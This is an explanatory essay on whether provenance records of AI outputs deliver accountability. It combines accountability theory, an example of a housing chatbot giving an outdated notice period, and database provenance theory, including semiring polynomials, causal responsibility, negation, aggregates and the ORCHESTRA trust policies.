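# Provenance tracking of AI outputs and whether it delivers accountability

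## What is provenance tracking, and what does accountability require?

Provenance tracking is the practice of recording where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Archivists in nineteenth-century France and the Netherlands began to group papers by the office or person that created them, because a document is hard to interpret or trust outside its original setting. Scientists now record the provenance of their data and calculations so that others can repeat the work. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for provenance records. A PROV record describes things (such as datasets or documents), the activities that used or produced them, and the people or software responsible for those activities.

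Provenance tracking of AI outputs means recording which model produced an output, from which sources and training data, and by which computation. Advocates often argue that if people can trace an output, they can hold someone accountable for it. Whether this is true depends on what the records contain and what accountability is.

### The history of one answer

Suppose a tenant asks the chatbot on a city housing office's website how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The chatbot replies "30 days" and links to a page on the office's site. But the law changed last year, and landlords must now give 60 days' notice.

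The history of that reply starts with training data. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers. In training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The developer could record each document's source, collection date and licence, and how it filtered them. But part of that record would have to come from suppliers. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) note in *Decision Provenance* that a training set may combine human input, system logs, material from data brokers and even the outputs of other models.

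Training produces a file of weights. The developer can record the code and settings used in the run, and can identify the file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. Anyone with a copy can later recompute the hash and check whether it matches. Often a second company trains the model a little further for a narrower use, and only that company can record what it added.

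When the tenant types a question, the chatbot's software builds a prompt, the full text that goes into the model. Here the prompt contains the question, the housing office's standing instructions, and a few passages from the office's website that a search step picked out as relevant. With this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the model draws on documents fetched for the question as well as what it learned in training. The office, or the contractor that runs the chatbot, could store all of this with dates, but the tenant has only the question and the reply.

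Ordinary record-keeping is weak at identifying exactly which AI system was running. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the public documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to deliver software and AI systems. An AI system's behavior depends on its combination of model version, instructions, tools and retrieval settings, any of which can change while the source code stays the same. Azarang found no platform whose default record includes a hash-based identity for that combination. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents assign version numbers instead, but reach them through pointers that an operator can redirect. In the case that prompted the survey, the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records of one system's build, and the only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. Because Azarang assessed only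 documentation, a vendor may keep better records than it advertises, though an outsider could hardly count on that.

Next, the company that hosts the model runs the weights on the prompt, with settings that control how much chance affects the choice of each word. It could log the model version, those settings, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) and the time. Outsiders cannot log any of this, because they cannot see the machine. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one in the documentation.

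The finished reply can carry a digital signature. The signer computes it from the text with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that it hasn't changed since. The check doesn't test accuracy, so a signed reply that says "30 days" would pass even if that figure were wrong.

The tenant then pastes the reply into a group chat, a neighbour quotes it on a public forum, and the post later ends up in a training set. Each service could log what it received and passed on, but no single party has a record of the whole chain. Singh and colleagues observe that visibility over data usually ends at boundaries like these, between pieces of software or between organisations.

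### What it means to hold someone to account

Most work on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from a political science paper on the institutions of the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). The paper traces the word back to bookkeeping in 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Bovens defines modern accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

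Every part of that has to be present. For Bovens, transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum examines it. The consequences need not be fines, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. But Bovens insists that some consequence be possible, since otherwise the actor is only handing over information.

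Computer scientists often define accountability more narrowly. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) cites as a landmark the work of Weitzner and colleagues, who proposed building systems that make data leaks easy to trace and leaving punishment to existing law. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) go further, saying that a protocol provides accountability if it can identify every party that causes a security violation by departing from the protocol. Under that definition, good enough records amount to accountability, whereas for Bovens they only start the process. The difference matters to the tenant because every component of the chatbot may have followed its protocol, in which case the narrower definition leaves no misbehaving party to identify.

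Computers also make it harder to establish who the actor is. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. First, so many people contribute to a system that none of them is plainly to blame, which is known as the problem of many hands. Second, developers treat errors as bugs that nobody could have avoided. Third, people blame the computer, which cannot bear moral blame. Fourth, software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them in the terms of service.

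Records help most with the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through reused models as difficult but technically possible. But the excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because statistical models always make some errors. They give the example of a hypothetical skin cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate. When it misdiagnoses a case, the developer can say that some errors were expected. A complete log of the error will not establish whether anybody was at fault, or override a disclaimer of liability.

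Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, tries to connect the engineers' records to the political relationship. Traceability in this sense requires establishing how a system worked, how it came into being and for what purpose, so that an overseer can compare the mechanical record with the goals of governance. For the housing office, this would mean recording who chose the pages the chatbot searches and who was responsible for keeping them current. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, had warned that such records are necessary but not enough. They do little if people ignore them or never see them. They also need protection from tampering between the event and the review, because oversight fails if the reviewed party can fool the overseer.

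### Decision provenance

Singh and colleagues argue for using records of data flow, which they call "decision provenance", as an accountability tool. They use the term to mean information about the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its effects, across both the design and operation of a system.

Singh and colleagues argue that research on algorithmic accountability focuses mostly on the inside of the model, while real systems are chains of components run by different organisations. For example, a sensor reading enters one predictive model, whose output goes into a database, and a second model uses that database before triggering an action. If the sensor is faulty, an investigator who examines only the second model will find nothing wrong with it. Data connects the components, so a record of its movements can show which components took part and, more importantly,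 which legal entities ran them. A regulator could use that record to audit a company, and a company could use it to check on a contractor or show that its own part was in order. The records can also help prevent errors, and Singh and colleagues suggest filtering out data that is past an expiry date. If the housing office had put a review date on each page, the search step could have skipped the stale one.

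There are two ways to collect such records. Developers can write logging into each application, which captures only what they thought to include. Alternatively, the operating system or platform can capture every flow of data between the programs running on it, which misses less but produces very large and complicated records. Neither method automatically captures what an employee intended, so people have to supply that part of the record.

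Singh and colleagues do not claim that this solves accountability. They point out that the records concern responsibilities with onerous consequences, which affects how far the record-keepers can be trusted. All three later tested part of that worry in *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 per cent said their organisation records information about its system automatically. The most common purpose, at 74 per cent, was to monitor or improve the system's performance, an engineering purpose rather than a legal one. Sixteen per cent of organisations had found problems in their records, such as missing details or inconsistencies. Twenty-three respondents said that employees had pushed back against the record-keeping or tried to evade it, and one described people making mass changes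 to meet their targets, then reversing them after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and worked with algorithmic systems of every kind, so the survey is better evidence that evasion happens than of how often it happens around language models.

### A five-part test

Taken together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask about any provenance scheme.

1. Can an investigator identify what produced the output: the model, its version, its instructions and its sources?
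2. Can the investigator reconstruct how these led to the output?
3. Can anyone judge whether the output was right?
4. Can anyone make a person or organisation answer for it?
5. Can the people it affected get it repaired?

The first two cover the information a forum needs, and the next two cover judgement, obligation and consequences. Repair goes beyond Bovens's definition, which requires only that the actor may face consequences. Repair belongs in the test because a housing office could pay a fine and still leave the wrong page online.

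Suppose the office kept complete records. The investigator finds the hash of the weights, the full prompt with the retrieved passage, the settings and the seed. The investigator then reruns the computation and gets "30 days" again. This answers the first two questions about as well as possible.

An investigator can't answer the third question from the log alone, because the log doesn't contain the current law. To find that "30 days" is wrong, the investigator has to look up the statute. Kroll distinguishes two meanings of "correct", which are that a system follows the rules people set for it and that those rules are the right ones. Rerunning the computation tests only the first. Azarang draws a similar distinction for the release of AI systems. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, traceability concerns how things relate, and justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at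 the time warranted the step. Only a check on justifiability can end in a refusal.

On the fourth question, the office can point to its contractor, the contractor to the developer of the model, and the developer to its terms of service. Even if the records show exactly what each of them did, the tenant might still have no right to see the log and no forum obliged to hear the complaint. Repair is even harder, because correcting the page would improve future replies but would not reach the copies in the group chat or return rent the tenant has already overpaid. Somebody would also have to search the logs for other tenants who received the same answer, and having the logs does not oblige anyone to do so.

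So a scheme can satisfy the first two parts but not the rest, because the first two concern events inside machines that their operators can log. Whether the answer is true depends on the world outside those machines, and a log doesn't give anyone the authority to demand an explanation or a refund.

Accountability can also be achieved without detailed provenance records. When the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996, investigators traced the failure to a software routine that tried to fit a number into a format too small for it. As Kroll recounts, nobody held any individual or team directly responsible, because programmers, designers, testers and managers had all had a chance to expose the fault. The European Space Agency was still clearly liable for the loss. Bovens describes this as a general strategy for dealing with the problem of many hands, in which the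 forum holds the organisation to account for the collective outcome without working out which official did what. A tribunal that took this approach could hold the housing office to the reply on its website without opening the log, and the tenant might need little more than a screenshot as evidence.

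## What does database theory say a record of derivation guarantees?

Rerunning the housing office's computation would show that the same inputs lead to the same reply, but not which inputs mattered or how. Database researchers have worked on that problem since the 1990s, for computations in which every step has an exact meaning. Their results show what a record of derivation can guarantee under very good conditions, and nobody should expect from a language model a guarantee that fails even under those conditions.

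A relational database stores facts in tables, called relations. Each row, or tuple, holds one fact. A query is an instruction for computing a new table from the stored ones. The provenance record starts from the stored rows, or base facts, which are assumed to be true.

### Four records of one answer

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, use a small travel website as their running example. One of its tables lists travel agencies, and the other lists the tours they offer. These are six of the eight rows, with a label for each:

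| Label | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, 415-1200 |
| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, Santa Cruz, 831-3000 |
| t3 | Tours | BayTours, San Francisco, cable car, $50 |
| t5 | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| t6 | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |
| t7 | Tours | HarborCruz, Monterey, boat, $200 |

A customer wants the name and phone number of every agency that runs boat tours. The database joins the tables, pairing each agency row with every tour row that has the same agency name. It keeps the pairs where the tour is by boat, copies out the name and phone number, and drops duplicates. The result has one row for BayTours and one for HarborCruz.

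The lineage of an output row is the set of all input rows that contributed to it. For HarborCruz this is {t2, t7}, and for BayTours it is {t1, t5, t6}. The BayTours set does not show that either of BayTours' two boat tours would have been enough to put it on the list.

Why-provenance records each alternative way of deriving an output separately. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced it to identify the source data that influenced whether an output exists. It consists of witnesses, which are sets of input rows that suffice to produce the output. Any larger set that contains a witness is also a witness, so the definition keeps only those that follow the steps of the query. BayTours has two of these, {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}.

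How-provenance also records how the query combined the rows. Suppose a second query lists every city where an agency runs tours, along with the agency's phone number, and counts each agency as running tours in its home city. BayTours appears under San Francisco because its cable car tour (t3) is there and because its office (t1) is there. In both cases the phone number comes from t1. The how-provenance is t1·t1 + t1·t3, where multiplication means "used together" and addition means "or alternatively". The why-provenance, {t1} and {t1, t3}, doesn't show that one derivation used t1 twice.

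Where-provenance records the exact cells from which a query copied a value. The boat query copied BayTours's name and phone number from t1, the agency's own entry. Neither boat tour appears in the where-provenance of that output row, although BayTours would not be on the list without a boat tour. An auditor with only this record could confirm that the database had copied the phone number correctly but could not find out why the agency qualified.

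A database can collect any of these records eagerly, by carrying labels as the query runs, or lazily, by reconstructing them later from the query, its output and the source tables. The eager method takes extra time and storage on every query, while the lazy method requires neither until somebody asks for a record. Cheney and colleagues point out that the lazy method fails if the source data is no longer available. An office that overwrites its web pages and keeps no old copies could not use it.

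### Provenance as algebra

In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) noticed that several database calculations work the same way. These calculations include counting duplicate rows, computing the probability of an answer and working out which answers survive if some rows are missing. Each one labels every row and combines the labels as the query runs, adding them when there are alternative ways to reach an output and multiplying them when the query joins rows. A label of 0 marks an absent row.

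The meaning of "add" and "multiply" depends on the labels. For counts they are ordinary arithmetic, and for true and false they are "or" and "and". The labels must always form a commutative semiring, which means that order and grouping make no difference to either operation, multiplication distributes over addition, multiplying by 0 gives 0, and adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Whole numbers satisfy these laws, and the definition does not require subtraction. Green and colleagues proved that the standard identities between queries, such as the rule that the order of merging two tables doesn't matter, hold for labelled tables exactly when the labels satisfy these laws.

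Their worked example uses a table with three rows: (a, b, c) labeled p, (d, b, e) labeled r, and (f, g, e) labeled s. The query checks every ordered pair of rows, including each row paired with itself. If the two rows agree in the middle column, it outputs the first value of the first row and the last value of the second. It then does the same for pairs that agree in the last column.

The output (d, e) arises in three ways. Row r matches itself in the middle column and again in the last column, and each match gives r·r. Row r also matches row s in the last column, where both have e, which gives r·s. Adding these gives the provenance polynomial 2r² + rs. The same calculation for (f, e) gives 2s² + rs.

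| Record | (d, e) | (f, e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {r, s} | {r, s} |
| Why-provenance | {r}, {r, s} | {s}, {r, s} |
| Minimal witnesses | {r} | {s} |
| Provenance polynomial | 2r² + rs | 2s² + rs |

The two outputs have the same lineage, so nobody could predict from it which one would survive a particular deletion. If someone deletes s, the first polynomial becomes 2r² and (d, e) survives, while the second becomes 0 and (f, e) disappears. If someone deletes r instead, (d, e) disappears and (f, e) survives.

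A valuation assigns each label a value, which can come from any commutative semiring. The main theorem is that, for any query built from the basic operations (selecting rows, dropping or renaming columns, joining and merging tables), evaluating the polynomial under a valuation gives the same result as running the query on rows that carried those values from the start. In symbols, q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄)), where v is the valuation, R̄ is the table with bare labels, and R is the table with values. For example, if the table contains five copies of row r and one of row s, the polynomial for (d, e) gives 2·5² + 5·1 = 55, and running the query on the table itself also produces 55 copies of (d, e).

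The database therefore needs to compute the polynomial only once, even if nobody yet knows how it will be used. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, illustrates this with two zoologists' notes. Sue has recorded that cats eat mice and that cats eat rats. Val has recorded that mice are gray and that rats are gray. A query that joins the notes finds that cats eat something gray, and either the facts about mice or the facts about rats are enough to derive this answer. Suppose Sue charges $10 for each fact, while Val charges $6 for the one about mice and $8 for the one about rats. Joint use adds the prices, and a choice between alternatives takes the lower total, so the answer costs $16. Now suppose Sue's facts are public, but Val's fact about mice is top secret and the one about rats is confidential. Joint use takes the stricter level, and a choice between alternatives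 takes the looser one, so a reader with confidential clearance may see the answer.

This guarantee is strong but conditional. The polynomial determines how the output's value follows from the values of the base facts, whether those are prices, clearances or degrees of trust, but the values themselves must come from elsewhere. The theorem also requires knowing which steps need several pieces of data together and which could use any one of them, which is explicit in a query language but not in a neural network.

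The simpler records can be derived from the polynomial by discarding information. Dropping the coefficients and exponents from 2r² + rs leaves r + rs, which is the why-provenance. Dropping every term that contains another whole term then leaves r, the minimal witness. Putting all the labels of the why-provenance into one set gives the lineage. In general, none of these steps can be reversed. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Tannen lists three different structures that have been called "lineage", and Green and colleagues used "why-provenance" for the flat set called lineage here. A contract that required a supplier to keep "lineage" would have to define the word, because only some of these records can show what happens when a base fact is removed.

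### From contribution to cause

Row s is in the lineage of (d, e), so in one sense it contributed, but the query would return (d, e) without it. Glavic (2021), in *Data Provenance*, sets out several stricter tests. A set of base facts is sufficient for an output if the query still returns that output when run on the set alone. For (d, e), the set {r} is sufficient, and so are {r, s} and the whole table. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, so only {r} is minimal. A base fact is necessary if every sufficient set contains it, so r is necessary.

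Necessity is a poor test when alternative inputs can produce the same result. BayTours stays on the list if either t5 or t6 is deleted, because the other remains. By this test neither boat tour is necessary, so boat tours seem to contribute nothing to the list.

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) deal with this in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* by adapting a definition of causation from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A row is an actual cause of an output if the output survives the deletion of some set of other rows, called a contingency, but disappears when the row is deleted as well. For t5 the contingency is {t6}, because BayTours's place on the list depends on t5 once t6 is deleted.

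The same definition also gives each cause a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(1 + n), where n is the size of its smallest contingency. For BayTours, t1 has responsibility 1, because deleting it alone removes the output, and the two boat tours have responsibility 1/2 each. A row that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

For (d, e), r has responsibility 1. The row s would be a cause only if some contingency left (d, e) in place but dependent on s. No contingency does this, because (d, e) doesn't need s while r is in the table and disappears once r is removed. So s has responsibility 0, even though it is in the lineage. Meliou and colleagues prove that, for queries like this one, the causes are exactly the rows that remain after crossing out every derivation that contains a shorter one. Here rs contains r, so crossing it out removes s.

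They show why the distinction matters with data from IMDb, the film database. A user thinking of Tim Burton's gothic films asks for the genres of all films by directors named Burton, and is surprised to see "Music" and "Musical" in the list. The lineage of those two answers has 137 rows, too many to be a useful explanation. When the causes of "Musical" are ranked by responsibility, four rows tie for the highest score, 1/3. One is *Sweeney Todd*, the only musical that Tim Burton has directed. The other three are the entries for the directors Tim, David and Humphrey Burton, which show that the query matched on surname alone. *Manon Lescaut*, one of Humphrey Burton's films, scores 1/5.

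Rival measures give different scores. Many researchers use the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a team's winnings. In one version, a row's score is the probability that adding it makes the output appear when rows are added to an empty database in random order. BayTours needs t1 and at least one boat tour, so t1 scores 2/3 and each tour scores 1/6. That makes t1 count for four times as much as a tour, compared with twice as much on the contingency measure. For HarborCruz, which has a single boat tour, both rows score 1 on the contingency measure and 1/2 on the Shapley value. Game theorists proved that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies certain axioms, but *Shapley Revisited* (2025) argues that those axioms are not enough to single out one measure for databases, and that no single measure is the valid one.

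The investigator's assumptions also affect the result. Meliou and colleagues let the user mark some rows as background that is not open to question. Suppose someone auditing the travel site marks t6 that way, perhaps because another department owns the data. Then BayTours is on the list whether or not t5 exists, and the responsibility of t5 falls from 1/2 to 0, even though the database hasn't changed. In an inquiry involving several organisations, each would have an interest in which rows are marked as background.

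### Causal responsibility is not a duty to answer

"Responsibility" in this sense measures how much an output depends on a row. It has little to do with accountability as Bovens defines it. In the IMDb example, every row may well be accurate. If there was a mistake, it was in the query, whose author searched for a surname when they wanted one particular director. The measure covers only rows of data, so it gives the author no score.

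Suppose the housing office kept notice periods in a table, and its chatbot looked them up. The row containing "30 days" would have responsibility 1 for the wrong reply. But the clerk who typed it may have done so correctly, before the law changed. The person at fault may be a colleague who was supposed to update the table but never touched it. An investigator would need the office's staff rules as well as its data to find that colleague.

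The scores are not shares of blame either, since for BayTours they add up to 2 rather than 1. They also shrink as the number of alternatives grows. If the office had repeated the outdated figure in a hundred rows, any of which would have produced the reply, the smallest contingency for each row would contain the other 99, and each row would have a responsibility of 1/100. Repeating the mistake would lower the score of every copy, but it would hardly reduce the office's duty to explain itself to the same degree.

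The calculation is still useful to a forum. An investigator can use it to narrow thousands of rows to a handful, and to clear a supplier whose data appears in the lineage but made no difference. Meliou and colleagues show that a database can find the causes of an answer quickly, even when the database is large, for any query that only selects rows, joins tables and drops columns. Computing the degree of responsibility is fast for some of these queries and NP-hard for others, which means that no known method is fast on every large table. One of the hard queries only joins three tables in a triangle, with each pair sharing a column.

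### Rewriting the query changes the record

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same answers on every possible database. Equivalent queries often leave different provenance.

The example with p, r and s shows how much the records of equivalent queries can differ. If duplicates don't matter, a programmer could delete the second half of that query without changing the answers on any table. Whenever two rows agree in the last column, the first half already produces their output by pairing the first of those rows with itself. But without the second half, the polynomial for (d, e) would be r² instead of 2r² + rs, and its lineage would be {r}. Row s was in the record only because of how somebody wrote the query.

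Cheney and colleagues give examples of the same effect for all four kinds of provenance. In the boat query, the programmer can take the agency's name from either table because the join ensures that the two names match. The where-provenance of "HarborCruz" in the output is then in t2 or t7, depending on a choice that no customer would notice. If different companies had supplied the two tables, that choice would determine which company the record lists as the source.

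Some of the stricter notions don't have this weakness. Cheney and colleagues prove that equivalent queries always have the same minimal witnesses if they use only the basic operations. Sufficiency, necessity, actual cause and responsibility are also unaffected by how a query is written because, as Glavic explains, they depend only on which outputs it returns for which inputs. This is a good reason to prefer these notions to plain lineage when assigning blame, since whoever writes the query can add to or remove from its lineage by rewriting it.

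Dependence on the query's wording is useful in debugging. A programmer wants to know which part of the query as written produced a bad row, and a record that was the same for every equivalent query wouldn't identify it. DBNotes, a system for attaching comments to data, follows the query as written by default, but it also has a mode that gathers the comments that any equivalent query would have carried along.

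### Absent facts

The basic theory covers queries in which adding a row can never remove an answer. Negation breaks that rule, and it is more common in ordinary questions than one might think. For example, "the notice period now in force" means the latest period that no later entry has replaced, so an answer of "30 days" depends on both the row containing that value and the absence of a newer row.

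Bienvenu and Figueira (2026), in *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*, show that the usual definitions can fail when a query contains negation. Their example database has two French fish stews, one with fish and the other with both fish and meat. The query asks whether any recipe has fish but no meat, and the first stew makes the answer yes. The usual test is whether base facts are sufficient to produce that answer. The fact that the second stew contains fish passes by itself, because a database containing only that fact has no record of the meat. The test therefore counts this fact as an explanation of the answer, although the second stew had nothing to do with it.

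They consider two main repairs, both of which exclude the second stew. In one, absent facts become part of the explanation, which then reads "the first stew has fish, and there is no record that it has meat". In the other, only facts in the database count, but the "no meat" condition has to hold in the full database. They conclude that queries with negation have no uniquely sensible definition of an explanation, or even of which facts are relevant. Listing absences is more informative, but a database lacks vastly more facts than it contains. The early definition of lineage crudely avoided this problem by including the whole of a second table whenever an answer depended on a row having no match in it.

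Meliou and colleagues had instead asked why an expected answer is missing. Their method treats missing rows as possible causes, but somebody first has to list the rows that might have been there. To use it, the housing office would need to know that an entry for 60 days ought to exist, which is what it had overlooked.

Extending the algebra to negation has been just as awkward. In *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, Grädel and Tannen (2017) give every fact one label for its presence and another for its absence, and set their product to 0. This eliminates any derivation that relies on a fact being both present and absent.

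Other researchers add a form of subtraction. For polynomials, it subtracts the coefficients term by term and stops at zero, so x − y is just x, because there is no y to take away. But then multiplication no longer distributes over subtraction. Evaluating the second bracket of (x + y)(x − y) first gives x² + xy, while multiplying out first gives x². Two standard ways of writing the same query would again leave different records. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) proved in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* that for some useful kinds of label, including a common scheme for security clearances, no definition of subtraction satisfies all the expected identities.

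Earlier researchers thought that polynomials and why-provenance escaped the problem. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) corrected this with proofs checked by computer in the proof language Lean. Record-keepers therefore face a trade-off. Provenance made of true-or-false expressions handles "not" cleanly and is the same for equivalent queries, but it can't count how many times a query derived an answer. Richer provenance can count, but it can differ between equivalent queries.

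### Totals and averages

Deleting one input to a sum, count or average usually changes the result without removing it, so asking whether the output survives is of little use. Glavic suggests a different definition of contribution, based on each input's share of the total. In an example with five grocery items whose prices add up to $13.45, the lettuce at $0.99 accounts for about 7 per cent and the apples at $3.99 for about 30 per cent.

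Labels on whole rows can't handle totals efficiently either. Suppose a department has three employees with salaries of 20, 10 and 15. To show the total after any possible deletion, the database would need a separate row for every combination of employees, and each extra employee doubles the number of combinations. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) attaches the labels to the values instead. The total becomes p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15, where ⊗ ties a label to a number. Setting p₃ to 0 deletes the third employee and leaves 30. The expression grows only modestly with the size of the table.

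That still left queries that test a total, such as "list the departments with at least two employees". The 2011 method wrote the comparison into the record as an unsolved formula, which it could not solve for some kinds of label, including those that databases use to compute probabilities. Sen and colleagues solved it by considering each possible subset of the employees, keeping the subsets that pass the test, and recording for each one that its employees are present and the others absent. With three employees and true-or-false labels, the record simplifies to the expected condition, "the first and second, or the first and third, or the second and third".

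They built this into ProvSQL, which adds provenance to an ordinary database, and found its speed acceptable on real data. The system rejects queries that take a total of totals. For at least one fixed query, even deciding whether any combination of the rows could pass the test is NP-complete.

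## What does a correct derivation leave open when a premise is wrong?

A provenance polynomial shows how an answer depends on its base facts, but not whether those facts are true. If one of them is false, the answer can be wrong even when every later step is correct. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) states exactly what a correct derivation guarantees and under what conditions. It proposes a design for retrieval-augmented generation in which the software gives the language model a set of certified facts, each with a record of its derivation.

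### A guarantee with two conditions

The design starts with a set of rules and a set of base facts, each accepted because a source supports it. A rule has the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", and no rule may rely on the absence of a fact. The software applies the rules to the base facts, adds the results, and repeats until no new facts appear. The process must stop because a finite list of people, places and other entities allows only finitely many facts. The final set is called the closure of the base facts.

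Wang and Wu assume source correctness, which means that every base fact is true, and rule soundness, which means that no rule leads from true facts to a false one. They prove that, under both assumptions, every fact in the closure is true. In symbols, Cl_T(E) ⊆ At(M), where E is the set of base facts, T is the set of rules, M is the state of affairs that the facts describe, and At(M) is the set of simple facts that hold in M.

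The proof is by induction on the rounds of rule application. Before the first round, the set contains only base facts, which are true by source correctness. Now suppose that everything in the set is true after some number of rounds. Each fact added in the next round comes from applying one rule to facts already in the set. Those facts are true, so the new fact is true by rule soundness. The proof therefore uses source correctness once, at the start, and rule soundness in every round.

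Suppose the housing office's software holds two base facts: landlords must give 30 days' notice of a rent increase, and the tenant's landlord gave notice on 1 June. The software uses one rule to add the notice period to the date of notice, which gives 1 July as the earliest date for the new rent. Rent is due that day, so the software uses a second rule to derive that the tenant owes the higher amount. Both rules are valid, but the law now requires 60 days' notice, so the new rent cannot start before 31 July and the tenant owes only the old rent on 1 July.

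Wang and Wu acknowledge that the theorem has to be conditional, because the fact that a system ingested a source doesn't prove the source is correct. They use "ground truth" to mean facts certified under a stated evidence policy, which may differ from what is true in the world.

They also separate two claims that developers often confuse. Extraction is a language model's report that a web page gives a notice period of 30 days, which shows only how the model read the page. Attestation is the claim that the page really gives that figure, which anyone can check by rereading it. In their design, a model may propose a base fact, but only a separate check, such as a human reviewer or a second extractor, can admit it. They recommend that operators publish this check's error rate. That rate would measure misreadings, not errors in the source, so the housing office's page would pass because the figure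 of 30 days does appear there.

The theorem is also limited to the facts that the software passes to the language model, and does not cover the sentences the model then writes.

If one base fact is false and the others are true, the theorem still applies to the set without the false fact. So if the rules are valid, every conclusion in the closure that has at least one derivation avoiding the false fact is still true. Finding those conclusions requires a record of alternative derivations, which is the main benefit of provenance when premises are in doubt.

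### Trusting and withdrawing base facts

Database researchers needed such a record for practical reasons. In 2007, Green and colleagues named two uses for their polynomials, trust conditions and deletion propagation, which both came from a data-sharing system called ORCHESTRA. Biologists keep many overlapping databases that often contradict one another, and they don't agree on which is right. *Provenance in ORCHESTRA* (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system lets each database's curators import data from the others and decide what to trust.

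The ORCHESTRA example has three databases of species names. GUS holds names and preferred names, BioSQL holds names, and uBio holds pairs of synonyms. Rules called mappings connect them. Mapping m1 copies names from GUS to BioSQL, and m2 copies each name and its preferred form from GUS to uBio. Mapping m3 adds to BioSQL any synonyms that uBio lists for names already there. ORCHESTRA records which rows and which mapping produced each new row.

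BioSQL's curator can then set a trust policy, for example to distrust GUS's data on the house fly and anything that came through m3. Two of BioSQL's four rows after the exchange are then trusted: the American cockroach, which was there from the start, and *Oscinella frit*, which came from GUS through m1. The house fly is distrusted because of its source, and *Drosophila melanogaster* because it came through m3. The policy covers both of the theorem's assumptions, since a curator can distrust a rule as well as a fact. Another database can apply a contradictory policy to the same record without repeating the exchange.

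Deletion propagation means working out which conclusions no longer follow when someone withdraws a base fact. ORCHESTRA deletes a row only if it can't be derived from the remaining source rows. The derivation has to start from source rows because derivations can be circular. The house fly's row in BioSQL, for example, has one derivation from GUS and another, through the mapping m3, that uses the row itself. If the derivation from GUS is lost, the circular one isn't a reason to keep the row.

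Deletion can also run upstream. If a curator finds a bad row in BioSQL, the best repair may be to delete the row in GUS that produced it, but that could remove good rows elsewhere. ORCHESTRA uses the provenance to look for such side effects on other databases, and passes the deletion back only if it finds none. Otherwise it stores the deletion in a local rejection table, which corrects the local database but leaves the error at the source.

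Tannen puts the overhead of ORCHESTRA's provenance at about 30 per cent. He says that recording which items a computation used together is "basically like keeping a log", but that judging trust also requires knowing which items were alternatives.

### Two sources that are really one

Suppose a hospital's software recommends 5 mg of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys. The manufacturer's leaflet (a) and a clinical guideline (b) both give this dose for such patients, and the patient's record (c) contains the kidney test. The record and either the leaflet or the guideline are enough to support the recommendation, so its provenance is ac + bc. A pharmacist gives the leaflet a trust score of 0.9, the guideline 0.8 and the record 0.95.

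One standard way to combine such scores is to multiply the scores of facts used together and take the highest result among the alternatives. The leaflet and the record give 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the guideline and the record give 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the recommendation scores 0.855. If the manufacturer withdraws the leaflet, its score, a, becomes 0. The recommendation's score then falls only to 0.76, because the guideline and the record still support the recommendation.

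Now suppose the guideline's dose was copied from the leaflet. Then b is not a base fact. Its provenance is ad, where d stands for the act of copying, and the recommendation's provenance is ac + adc. Both terms contain a, so withdrawing the leaflet removes both derivations of the recommendation.

The hospital's software would still report 0.76, because it began recording when someone loaded the guideline. Everything in its record could be accurate. Starting the record earlier would only move the problem. The hospital could trace the leaflet to a clinical trial, and the trial to laboratory measurements, but it would eventually have to take some input as given.

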